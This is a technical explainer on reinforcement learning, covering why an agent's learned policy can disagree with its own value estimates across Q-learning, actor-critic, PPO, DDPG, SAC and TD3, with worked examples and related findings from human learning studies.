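# When a reinforcement learning agent's policy disagrees with its own value estimates

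## Policies, value estimates and what a disagreement between them is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many such agents learn both a rule for selecting actions and an estimate of how much reward to expect from a given situation, or from a given action in it. The two mostly agree, because designers usually train the rule with the help of the estimates. But an agent can also keep selecting one action while its own estimates rank another higher. Some would take this as a sign that choosing is an internal state distinct from preferring. Whether that is right depends on what the rule and the estimates are, and on how one can tell that they conflict.

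### The basic terms

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how the state changes with the action. A state is the situation the agent faces, such as a chess position or the joint angles of a robot. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In chess, the reward might be 0 until the last move and 1 for a win.

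The return is the sum of the rewards from now on. Researchers usually discount it by multiplying the next step's reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

A policy, π(a|s), gives each available action a probability in a given state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent goes on acting by its policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, so it allows for one departure from the policy and then a return to it. Each can be computed from the other:

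Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Value and reward are easy to confuse, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls. For example, a quiet chess move earns no reward but may still have a high value.

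The advantage is the action value minus the state value, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the benefit of taking that action instead of following the current policy. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero. The greedy action is the one with the highest action value, and a greedy policy always takes it.

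These quantities are exact in principle, but a working agent has only estimates of them, stored in a table or a neural network, and the estimates may be poor. A disagreement here is a case where the policy or the final choice ranks actions differently from the agent's own estimates, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

### Agents with one part and agents with two

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns only action values. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. To act, it picks the action with the highest estimate in the current state. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, write this rule as an operator whose only learned input is Q. The greedy choice always reflects the current estimates because there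 is no separately learned policy that could lag behind them.

A Q-learning agent must sometimes take an action that it rates lower, because it learns little about actions it never tries. Under the common ε-greedy scheme, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε, so with ε = 0.1 and two actions it takes the lower-rated one 5% of the time. These choices depart from its value estimates only because of the random selection.

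Even in this simple design, exploration can also make an agent's value estimates refer to a different policy from the one it follows. In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning learns values for the shortest route, which runs along the edge, but the agent's random steps sometimes take it over. Those values are correct for an agent that always acts greedily but too high for this one, which still explores.

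Other agents have a policy but no value estimates. Evolutionary methods run many fixed policies, keep the ones that collected the most reward, and vary them at random. The simplest policy gradient methods adjust a single policy, raising the probability of actions that were followed by high returns. Such a policy often contains one number h(s,a) for each action, and a soft-max function turns these numbers into probabilities in proportion to exp(h). Researchers call these numbers "action preferences", but they are not forecasts of return. Where one action is best, training can push its preference up without limit, whereas an estimate of its action value would settle at a finite number. An agent of this kind may choose badly, but its policy can't disagree with its value estimates because it has none.

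Actor-critic agents have both a policy and a value estimate. In the version that Vernade and colleagues present, the actor is a policy that selects actions, and the critic estimates the long-term value of those actions with a separate set of parameters. The critic's output shapes the actor during training, but the actor can select an action without using it. AlphaZero-style game players also have a separate policy and value estimate, as two outputs of one network, and add a tree search that uses both. In these designs, unlike the other two, the learned policy and the learned value estimate can disagree.

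### A junction

Suppose an agent reaches a junction. The left passage leads to a prize 50% of the time, and the right passage leads to the same prize 70% of the time. The prize is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the end of the passage. Under its policy, the agent goes left 90% of the time.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
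| Action value | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Advantage | −0.02 | +0.18 |

The correct state value of the junction is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. Suppose the agent's critic estimates only state values and has learned exactly this number. Its forecast is perfect, since the average reward over thousands of episodes would be 0.52, even though the policy takes the worse turn nine times in ten.

The state value of 0.52 is the expected return of an agent with that habit, so it does not conflict with the habit. It could not conflict with the policy, because a single number for the junction does not rank the actions. The value would also be 0.52 if left were worth 0.54 and right 0.34, in which case the policy would be favoring the better turn.

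State values can rank actions only if one knows where each action leads. The two passages are also states, with values 0.5 and 0.7. A one-step lookahead ranks actions by the estimated value of the states they lead to, plus any reward on the way, and here it ranks right above left. So the state value is consistent with the policy, but the lookahead, which uses equally accurate values from the same critic, ranks the policy's usual choice lower.

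The lookahead needs a model, which is a way to predict the next state. In board games, the rules provide one, so a program can compare the values of the positions that follow each legal move. A robot on unfamiliar ground has to learn a model or work without one. A learned model also introduces its own errors. If it wrongly predicts that turning right leads into a dead end, the lookahead will misrank the turns even if every state value is accurate. Any agreement or disagreement with the policy then reflects the model more than the values. A critic that estimates action values avoids this problem because its outputs already rank the actions.

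### Measuring the disagreement

The value gap is the highest estimated action value minus the estimated value of the chosen action. At the junction it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 when the agent goes left and zero when it goes right.

Theorists use several similar quantities that differ in which values they compare. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) defines an action's gap in the same way but with optimal values, which assume the best possible play afterwards. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) uses a "greedy defect", which measures how far a policy falls short of maximizing its fitted critic in each state. The greedy defect is closer to the subject of this report because a fitted critic can be wrong.

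*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) proves that, when the gaps are computed from optimal values, a deterministic policy's total shortfall from the best achievable return over a fixed number of steps equals the expected sum of the one-step gaps along the policy's own path. The equality also holds for the mixed policy at the junction, where there is only one decision. The expected gap is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the shortfall is 0.7 − 0.52 = 0.18. With estimated values the equality no longer holds, and the gap measures only what the agent would lose if its estimates were right.

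The value gap is measured in units of reward, so it shows how much is at stake if the scale of the returns is known. A gap of 0.2 is large when the largest possible return is 1 and trivial when returns run into the hundreds. Random error in the estimates also tends to inflate the gap. If ten actions are equally good, the highest of their estimates will tend to be above the true value, and nearly any choice will show a positive gap.

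Rank disagreement measures whether the policy and the value estimates put actions in the same order. The simplest version checks whether the policy's most probable action also has the highest estimated value. A fuller version counts the pairs of actions that the policy and the estimates put in opposite orders. The junction has one pair, and it is reversed. Because the measure ignores the size of differences, it can be used to compare agents whose rewards have different scales, but it treats a reversal between 0.700 and 0.699 the same as one between 0.7 and 0.

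The third measure compares whole distributions. First one turns the values into a policy, for instance by giving each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/η), where η is a temperature: the lower it is, the more probability goes to the top action. Then one computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy π and this value-based policy π_Q:

KL(π ‖ π_Q) = Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π_Q(a|s)]

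The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. At the junction, a temperature of 1 gives a value-based policy that goes right 55% of the time and a divergence of 0.45. A temperature of 0.1 gives one that goes right 88% of the time and a divergence of 1.60. The divergence grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Only the temperature changed between these figures, so a KL divergence means little unless the reader knows how the value-based policy was built.

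The divergence can also be large when the policy and the values agree on which action is better. A policy that turns right 99% of the time ranks the turns as the values do, but its divergence at temperature 1 is 0.54, higher than the 0.45 of the policy that mostly goes the wrong way. This happens because KL divergence depends on differences in confidence as well as ranking. The value gap and the rank test are more direct evidence of whether an agent's choice contradicts its estimates.

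### What a disagreement implies about the policy

The policy improvement theorem connects these measures to performance. Let π be the current policy and π′ another one, and suppose that in every state the actions of π′ have, on average, an action value under π at least as high as the state value under π. Then π′ earns at least as high an expected return as π from every state. If the average is strictly higher in some state, π′ earns strictly more from that state. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for the special case where π′ is greedy with respect to the values of π.

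The theorem isn't obvious, because action values describe a single departure from the old policy, while the new policy departs every time. The proof adds one step of π′ at a time. By assumption, following π′ for one step and then π is at least as good as following π throughout. This holds from every state, including the one where the switch to π happens, so taking a second step of π′ before switching is at least as good as taking only one. By the same argument, three steps are at least as good as two, and so on until π′ has replaced π entirely.

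At the junction, always going right has a value of 0.7, compared with 0.52 for the current policy. Any policy that turns right more than 10% of the time is an improvement, and an even split has a value of 0.6. More generally, a policy can be improved whenever it disagrees with accurate action values by giving one action more probability than another of higher value. Such a policy puts some probability on an action whose value is below the maximum, so its state value is also below that maximum and the greedy action has a positive advantage.

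A policy can rank actions correctly without being optimal. For example, a policy that goes right 90% of the time ranks the turns correctly but earns 0.68 where 0.7 is possible. A policy is optimal only when no action in any state has a positive advantage. *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024) defines an "advantage gap function", essentially the largest advantage available in each state, and uses it to derive upper and lower bounds on how far a policy is from optimal.

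A policy can also improve and still disagree with its value estimates. Oren and colleagues discuss a common update that multiplies each action's current probability by exp(Q/η) and rescales. At the junction with η = 0.1, this update cuts the share of left turns from 90% to 55% and raises the expected return from 0.52 to 0.59, but left is still the most probable action. An agent that improves in small steps can therefore contradict its own estimates for some time while learning as intended.

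How much of this applies to real agents depends first on how accurate their estimates are. Oren and colleagues define greedification as any change that raises the policy's average estimated value, and note that it guarantees improvement when the action values are exact, but not when they are approximate. If the agent estimates the right turn at 0.7 and its true value is 0.4, the present policy earns 0.49 and always going right would earn only 0.4. The value gap is 0.2 whether or not the estimate is accurate, so a poor policy with good estimates and a decent policy with bad estimates can look the same from inside the agent.

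The theorem also assumes that the policy can change in one state without changing in others. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* introduces a "policy-compatibility gap" because its algorithm fits one policy to an average over states, whereas the greedy defect compares actions separately in each state. In a small textbook example, an agent moves along a corridor of three states that look identical to it. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the left and right actions swap their effects in the middle state. An agent that chooses right 95% of the time has an expected return below −44, and one that chooses left 95% of the time has an expected return below −82. The best available policy chooses right about 59% of the time and has an expected return of about −11.6. An observer who could tell the three states apart would find a better action in each, and a positive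 value gap whenever the agent failed to take it, but no policy available to the agent could close all those gaps.

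## How an actor learns from a critic

Each training step moves an actor-critic agent's policy a little in a direction given by its value estimates, rather than copying the estimates into the policy. The effects of earlier steps remain. How far the policy can differ from the estimates, and for how long, depends on the form of the step.

### From pole balancing to the policy gradient theorem

Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson gave the design its classic form in 1983. Their program had to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its only feedback was a −1 when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track, possibly long after the push that caused the failure. They divided the possible situations into 162 regions and gave the program two learning parts. One chose the push in each region. The other learned to predict failure from each region,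 and any change in its prediction served as a reward or penalty for recent pushes. The program therefore became less likely to repeat a push that took the cart from a safe region to a dangerous one, even before the pole fell.

Researchers who study animals have also used the design. For example, *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* credits it to Barto and colleagues and applies it to avoidance learning.

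The 1983 work was a demonstration by simulation. In 1999, Sutton, David McAllester, Satinder Singh and Yishay Mansour published the policy gradient theorem, which explains why updates of this kind can raise the expected return. Let J be the expected return from the start, and let ∇ stand for the rate of change as the policy's parameters change. Then

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. The weight d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. The formula has no term for the change in d(s), even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits.

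The proof starts from V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a). Differentiating this gives one term for the change in the action probabilities and another for the change in the action values. The immediate reward does not depend on the policy, so the action values change only through the values of the next states, which can be differentiated in the same way. Each repetition adds a term ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) for the states reached at that step, weighted by the chance of reaching them.

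The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0. Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state therefore leaves the gradient as it was. Researchers call such a number a baseline, and the usual choice is V(s), which turns the action values into advantages:

∇J = E[A(s,a) ∇ ln π(a|s)]

Here E is an average over the states the agent visits, weighted as before, and the actions it takes there. At the junction with the two passages, turning right had an advantage of 0.18 and a probability of 0.1. By the theorem, the expected return rises with the soft-max preference for right at a rate of 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018.

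The theorem uses the true action values, but the 1999 paper also proved that an approximate critic gives the exact gradient if its form matches the policy's in a particular way and its training has converged. Neural network critics rarely meet those conditions, so in practice the actor follows an approximate gradient.

### One update

The simplest actor-critic agent makes an update after every action. It acts, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and computes the temporal-difference (TD) error:

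δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The TD error is the difference between two forecasts of the same return. V(s) is the forecast before the action, and r + γV(s′) is the forecast one step later, when part of the outcome is known. A positive error means the later forecast is higher. If the critic's state values are exact, the average TD error after taking action a in state s equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the quantity needed in the theorem. A single TD error is then a noisy sample of the advantage.

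The agent then uses δ twice. With step sizes α for the critic and β for the actor, the updates are

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

h(s,a) ← h(s,a) + βδ(1 − π(a|s)) for the action taken

h(s,b) ← h(s,b) − βδπ(b|s) for every other action b

The factors in the last two lines come from differentiating the logarithm of the soft-max. At the junction, where the policy turns left 90% of the time, one visit with both step sizes at 0.1 has these effects:

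| Turn taken | TD error | New value of the junction | New probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7 − 0.52 = +0.18 | 0.538 | 10.3% |
| Left | 0.5 − 0.52 = −0.02 | 0.518 | 10.004% |

Whichever way the agent turns, it becomes more likely to turn right in the future. It learns this as it enters the passage, before it knows whether the prize is there. Because the agent turns left nine times as often as right, the changes to the junction's value cancel on average, but the changes to the policy do not.

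The critic and the actor use the same error differently. The critic moves its forecast toward the observed outcome, which makes later errors smaller. The actor adds the errors to a running total. Hernaus, Gold and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Impaired Expected Value Computations Coupled With Overreliance on Stimulus-Response Learning in Schizophrenia* that the actor therefore comes to favor choices that have turned out better than expected more often than worse, without an exact estimate of what each choice is worth.

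### PPO and the disposable critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to batches of experience. The agent acts for a while, often thousands of steps, without changing its policy. It then estimates the advantage of each action it took, usually with a weighted sum of TD errors:

Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the TD error for the action and δ₁ is the TD error for the next step. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first error counts. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the return the agent collected minus V(s).

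PPO makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive estimated advantages and lowering the others. It limits each change by means of the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability. For each action taken, it maximizes

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is commonly 0.2. If an action had a probability of 10% and a positive estimated advantage, its sample stops pushing once the probability reaches 12%. Other samples can push it further, but the rule tends to keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. Meanwhile, the critic's parameters move to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and the returns.

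The critic's output is used only to calculate Â and to train the critic itself. To act, the agent feeds the state into the policy network and samples from the resulting action probabilities. If an engineer deletes the critic after the last update, the agent will therefore take the same actions, given the same states and random numbers. If the policy and the critic share layers, the engineer has to keep those layers and can delete only the value output. Deleting the critic rules out further training of the same kind, but the agent's ability to act without it bears on whether choosing is separate from preferring.

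Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, treat the policy search as the main problem and the critic only as an aid to it.

Even during training, the policy may depend only weakly on whether the critic is accurate. Suppose that λ = 1 and that the critic predicts 5 at the junction instead of 0.52. Every outcome now falls far short of the prediction, so each update lowers the probability of whichever turn the agent took. But left outcomes fall short by 4.5 on average and right outcomes by only 4.3. When these updates are weighted by how often the agent takes each turn, the expected change in the preference for right is the same as with a perfect critic, though the updates are much noisier.

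At lower values of λ, the critic's errors do change the direction of the policy update, because its forecasts for later states replace outcomes the agent observed. If the critic wrongly gives the left passage a value of 0.9, at λ = 0 every left turn produces a positive error until training corrects the estimate. A PPO agent's policy may still be sound even though its critic's forecasts are poor.

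### DDPG and SAC: climbing an action value

A robot joint can apply any torque within a range, so there is no short list of actions to compare. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2015, handles this with a critic that takes both the state and the action as input and estimates Q(s,a). The actor outputs one action, μ(s). To train the actor, the algorithm computes how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and then adjusts the actor's parameters so that its output moves in the direction of higher estimated value:

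∇J ≈ E[∇_a Q(s,a) ∇μ(s)], with the first gradient taken at a = μ(s)

Suppose the critic's estimate for a torque a in some state is 1 − (a − 0.6)², which peaks at 0.6, and the actor currently outputs 0.2. The slope there is 0.8. If the output can move freely, a gradient step with step size 0.1 moves it to 0.28, and the next to 0.344. The distance to the peak shrinks by a fifth each time, and after ten steps the output is about 0.56.

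Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, also trains its actor by following the slope of a learned action value. The actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out. Standard versions train two critics and use the lower estimate, because an actor trained to maximize a single critic's estimates tends to find actions that the critic overrates.

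DDPG and SAC agents can also act without their critics after training, but their actors learn differently from PPO's. In PPO, the actor learns from the returns of actions that the agent took, and the critic makes those returns less noisy. In DDPG and SAC, rewards train the critic, and the actor learns only from the critic's estimates. If the critic's estimate is high for a torque the agent has never tried, the actor will move toward that torque.

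A PPO critic usually estimates only state values, so ranking actions with it requires a model of where each action leads. A DDPG or SAC critic can score any action directly, so an observer can find a value gap without a model by searching for an action that the critic scores higher than the actor's choice. Such a gap is more surprising in DDPG or SAC than in PPO, because the actor was trained to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

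### How long the actor lags

A soft-max actor can be slow to follow its critic. Suppose the actor's preference for action a exceeds its preference for b by 2 units, so it chooses a 88% of the time. The critic now estimates the value of a at 1.0 and b at 1.5. Assume these estimates stay fixed and the actor follows the expected gradient with step size 0.1.

Let p be the probability of a. The average value under the policy is 1.5 − 0.5p, so the advantages are −0.5(1 − p) for a and +0.5p for b. The update multiplies each advantage by the probability of its action and by the step size. One step therefore lowers a's lead by

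2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × p(1 − p) = 0.1p(1 − p)

At p = 0.88 this is only about 0.0105. The steps grow as the policy becomes less certain, and they reach 0.025 at an even split. Treating the process as continuous and adding up the time gives a general formula for the number of steps until the actor is indifferent:

N ≈ (m + sinh m) / (βΔ)

Here m is the initial lead, Δ is the difference between the critic's two estimates, and sinh m = (eᵐ − e⁻ᵐ)/2. With m = 2, Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the result is a little over 112 steps. The actor still chooses action a 79% of the time after 50 steps and 58% after 100. By symmetry, it takes about another 112 steps to choose action b 88% of the time.

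The factor p(1 − p) causes most of the delay. The agent seldom tries b, and its updates after taking a are small because a is already close to certain. The lag therefore grows roughly exponentially with the initial lead. With the same critic, the actor takes about 626 steps to reach equal probabilities from a lead of 4 (98% on a), and about 4,150 from a lead of 6. At the junction, where the policy turns left 90% of the time and the values differ by only 0.2, it takes about 332 steps.

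A greedy value-based agent with the same estimates would choose b next time. Vernade and colleagues describe policy iteration, which makes the same kind of switch in every state. It computes the action values of the current policy, then changes the policy to choose the highest-valued action in each state.

The delay also depends on the update rule. If the agent multiplies each action's probability by exp(0.1Q) and rescales, a's lead falls by 0.05 at every step, however certain the policy is, and reaches zero after 40 steps. An actor may therefore strongly favor a only because a used to have the higher estimate and the updates since then have been small. Other disagreements have causes that further training does not remove.

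The calculation kept the critic fixed, but in a working agent the critic's target changes with the policy. If the junction policy suddenly switched to always turning right, the correct value would rise from 0.52 to 0.7. A critic with a step size of 0.1 would, on average, close a tenth of the remaining gap per visit and come within 0.01 of the new value after 28 visits. Until then, its estimate would partly reflect the old policy.

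Prakash and colleagues note that PPO and SAC update the actor and critic at the same time, each using the other's parameters from the previous round. They show that in a simple one-step problem such updates can circle the solution without converging, even when the actor and critic learn at different speeds. Their algorithm takes many critic steps for each actor step and accounts for how the critic will respond to the actor's change. With both modifications, it matched or beat PPO on a range of control tasks. Their convergence proof, which assumes a linear critic, also requires the actor to learn much more slowly than the critic. The recommended design therefore includes some lag in the actor, because a critic cannot evaluate a policy that changes faster than the critic can learn.

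### When the optimum ties policy to value

In some agents, a fully trained policy and the value estimates determine each other. This happens when the objective includes a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is: H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s). SAC has such an objective. In each state, the ideal policy maximizes

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + τH

where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. The action values here also count the entropy bonuses that the agent will earn in later states.

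To find the maximum, one adds a Lagrange multiplier, κ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 and sets the derivative for each action to zero:

Q(s,a) − τ ln π(a|s) − τ − κ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every action. Calling their sum V(s) and rearranging gives

τ ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The temperature τ times an action's log-probability equals its advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Because the probabilities must sum to 1, V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), which is the state value with the entropy bonus included. These advantages are never positive because log-probabilities are never positive, whereas ordinary advantages average to zero under the policy.

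With the critic from the lag example and a temperature of 0.25, the optimal policy chooses b 88% of the time and a 12%, and the state value is 1.532. For each action, the temperature times the log of its probability equals the action's value minus the state value. For b, 0.25 × ln 0.881 = −0.032, which equals 1.5 − 1.532. For a, 0.25 × ln 0.119 = −0.532, which equals 1.0 − 1.532.

The action values and the temperature determine the policy, and the policy and the temperature determine every advantage. A policy that chooses action a 88% of the time implies that a is worth 0.5 more than b. The lagging actor has this policy, but the critic's estimates put a 0.5 below b, so the actor and critic differ by 1.0 on the relative value of the two actions.

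At the optimum, the policy always ranks actions in the same order as the values, but the agent still takes the lower-valued action 12% of the time, with a value gap of 0.5. The entropy bonus causes this behavior, which isn't a conflict between the policy and the values. The identity is therefore a better test of disagreement here than the raw value gap, but using it requires knowing the temperature, which some versions of SAC adjust during training.

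For any set of estimated action values, some policy satisfies the identity, and SAC trains its actor toward that policy. A perfect fit would show that the actor has reached it, but not that the critic's estimates are accurate.

### Telling the two kinds of learner apart by their choices

An actor-critic learner and a Q-learner can behave alike throughout training but store different information. Psychologists have devised a test that can reveal this difference from the learner's choices alone. The learner sees two pictures at a time and picks one. In a gain pair, picking the better picture wins a coin 90% of the time, and picking the worse one wins a coin 10% of the time. In a loss-avoidance pair, no coin can be won. Picking the better picture loses a coin 10% of the time, and picking the worse one loses a coin 90% of the time.

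Each pair is a state, so the critic learns one value for it. Each trial ends with its outcome, so the TD error, which psychologists call the reward prediction error, is the outcome minus the pair's value. If the learner picks both pictures equally often, the averages are as follows, in coins:

| Picture | Value | Value of its pair | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent winner | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
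| Infrequent winner | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Frequent loss-avoider | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Frequent loser | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Keeping a coin when a loss was likely exceeds expectations by as much as winning a coin when a win was uncertain. As the learner chooses the better pictures more often, the values of the two pairs rise in parallel and the errors for the two better pictures shrink together. The actor therefore ends up with about the same weight for the picture that often wins a coin and the picture that often avoids losing one, although their values differ by one coin.

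In simple models that change only the chosen picture's weight, the equality depends on the critic having learned each pair's baseline. If the critic starts at zero, early wins inflate the weights of both gain pictures, and early losses lower the weights of both loss pictures. The full soft-max gradient also changes the unchosen picture's weight, so the baseline cancels on average from the first trial.

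The test phase combines pictures from different pairs and gives no feedback. A Q-learner choosing between the frequent winner and the frequent loss-avoider compares 0.9 with −0.1 and picks the winner, while a pure actor-critic learner is roughly indifferent. An actor-critic learner even picks the less valuable picture when choosing between the infrequent winner and the frequent loss-avoider. The winner is worth slightly more, 0.1 against −0.1, but the actor has a negative weight for it and a positive weight for the loss-avoider.

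James Gold and colleagues gave this test to people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers in *Negative Symptoms and the Failure to Represent the Expected Reward Value of Actions* (2012). They suspected that some patients' lack of motivation reflects trouble representing the value of actions. Over 160 trials, participants learned two pairs of landscape pictures in which they could win money and two in which they could avoid losing it. The better picture led to the good outcome 90% of the time in one pair of each kind and 80% in the other. Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues recount in *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy* (2017) that patients with severe apathy learned poorly from gains but normally from avoided losses, and did not prefer the pictures that usually won money to those that usually avoided a loss. According to the review *Mechanisms Underlying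 Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia*, healthy participants chose the winning pictures significantly more often than patients did.

Gold's team fitted a hybrid model in which a parameter sets how much Q-learning and actor-critic learning each contribute to choice. In *COMPASS*, Yousefi, Paulk and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed data from 63 of the participants: 26 healthy volunteers, 19 patients with severe negative symptoms, such as apathy, and 18 with milder ones. Their version of the hybrid model reproduced the pattern in the learning phase. The volunteers and the patients with milder symptoms were more accurate on gain pairs than on loss-avoidance pairs, and the patients with severe symptoms showed the reverse.

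Later studies did not find the same group difference in the critical choice. Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues used simpler pictures and analyzed 57 patients and 18 healthy participants. Healthy participants and patients with high or low apathy all preferred the frequent winner to the frequent loss-avoider, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.79). Luther, Raugh and Strauss (2025), in *Probabalistic reinforcement learning impairments predict negative symptom severity and risk for conversion*, compared 46 young people at high risk of psychosis with 51 controls and also found no group difference in this choice, although at-risk participants who chose the winner less often tended to be less sociable. The largest study, *Value representation in youth psychopathology* by Millman, Gold and colleagues (2026), tested 708 people but fitted only a Q-learning model, so it did not estimate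 how much each kind of learning contributed.

Hartmann-Riemer's other comparison is more informative about the learning mechanism. All three groups strongly preferred the frequent loss-avoider to the infrequent winner (p < 0.001 in each), even though the infrequent winner had the higher value. A pure Q-learner with accurate estimates would not show this preference, and a pure actor-critic learner would not have preferred the frequent winner to the frequent loss-avoider. Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues conclude that people combine learning from prediction errors with some representation of expected value.

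Hernaus and colleagues looked for the same mixture in another way. Their 42 patients and 36 healthy volunteers learned about pictures that were rewarded 75% of the time, either in a block with 90% pictures or in a block with 60% pictures. If the learner always picked the better picture, a critic that learns one baseline per block would estimate the average reward at about 0.825 in the richer block and 0.675 in the poorer one. A 75% picture would then yield 0.075 less than the baseline in the richer block and 0.075 more in the poorer one, so an actor trained on those errors should favor the picture from the poorer block. Patients did so slightly (p = 0.04) and volunteers showed no preference (p = 0.99), but the direct comparison between the groups was not significant (p = 0.21).

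These tests can show that a learner's choices do not follow absolute values, but not that the learner has a separate policy. A learner might store only values, each measured relative to the other picture in its pair. The frequent winner and the frequent loss-avoider would then have equal relative values, just as they have equal weights in an actor. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* supports this alternative with experiments that changed which options appeared together. After one kind of change, performance fell to chance, as it would if people had learned only a policy for the old pairs. After another, participants still preferred the relatively better option, which policy learning could not explain.

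## Why a trained actor departs from its critic

An actor that only lags behind its critic will catch up if the critic's estimates stop changing. Other disagreements remain after training has settled, and they have several causes. Not all of these disagreements are errors by the actor, because the action the critic rates highest is sometimes worse than the one the actor chooses.

### A soft robot's choice

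In *Adaptive actuation of magnetic soft robots using deep reinforcement learning*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) trained agents to move 20 mm strips of rubbery material containing magnetic powder. The strips bend when the surrounding magnetic field changes. A hundred times a second, the agent could raise or lower the field along each of two axes by up to 0.3 millitesla (mT). Its reward was proportional to how far the middle of the strip had moved forward. They used TD3, a 2018 refinement of DDPG that, like SAC, trains two critics.

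After training, the researchers examined four moments, when each of two robots was at its highest and lowest points. They used the critic to estimate the value of a grid of possible magnetic field changes and marked the actor's choice on the resulting map. At three of the four moments, the actor chose the action with the highest estimated value. At the fourth, it changed the field by +0.3 mT on the first axis and −0.3 mT on the second, while the critic's estimate was highest at about −0.15 and −0.3 mT. The robot still crawled forward. The distance between the two actions does not show how much their estimated values differed, because a critic's estimates can be nearly the same for very different actions.

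Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limited accuracy of a neural network policy. The actor's choice was also at a corner of the permitted range. Designers usually bound an actor's output with a function that flattens near the limits, so the actor receives almost no training signal there. If early training drove this actor into the corner, it could have been slow to leave when the critic's estimates changed. It could also have been stuck at a local peak of the critic's estimates.

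### Local peaks

DDPG and TD3 train the actor to climb the critic's curve of action values, which works well if the curve has one peak. Suppose instead that the critic's estimate for a torque a between −1 and 1 is

Q(a) = max(0.6 − 4(a + 0.5)², 1 − 4(a − 0.5)²)

This curve has a peak of 0.6 at a = −0.5 and a peak of 1 at a = 0.5, with a valley at −0.05. An actor whose output starts at −0.1 is on the left slope. With a step size of 0.05, its output moves to −0.26, then to −0.356, and after ten steps it is within 0.003 of −0.5. The slope at −0.5 is zero, so the actor stays there with a value gap of 0.4. If it had started at 0, it would have reached the higher peak.

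Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, using modified versions of standard simulated robots. Only actions inside certain regions had any effect, so the critic's curve had several peaks. In a restricted pendulum task, they found a TD3 actor at one of the lower peaks. In the ordinary pendulum task, a single actor was enough.

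Their remedy, SAVO, trains additional actors. Once the first actor has proposed an action, the algorithm raises all lower parts of the curve to that action's value and trains a second actor on the result. In the example, every value below 0.6 rises to 0.6, so the left peak disappears and the only remaining slope leads to the action 0.5. A flat stretch gives an actor no direction to move in, so SAVO trains the actor on a smoothed approximation of the raised curve. The agent then takes the proposed action with the highest estimated value.

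To test whether a single actor was the obstacle, Jain and colleagues removed two of the three actors from a fully trained agent. The critic was unchanged, but performance dropped significantly, so the remaining actor had been missing better actions that the critic could identify. Resetting a TD3 agent's network during training, another common remedy for early mistakes, did not help in the task where they tried it. The extra actors slowed decisions. In one comparison, the time per decision rose from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds, while the return rose from about 1,100 to about 3,500.

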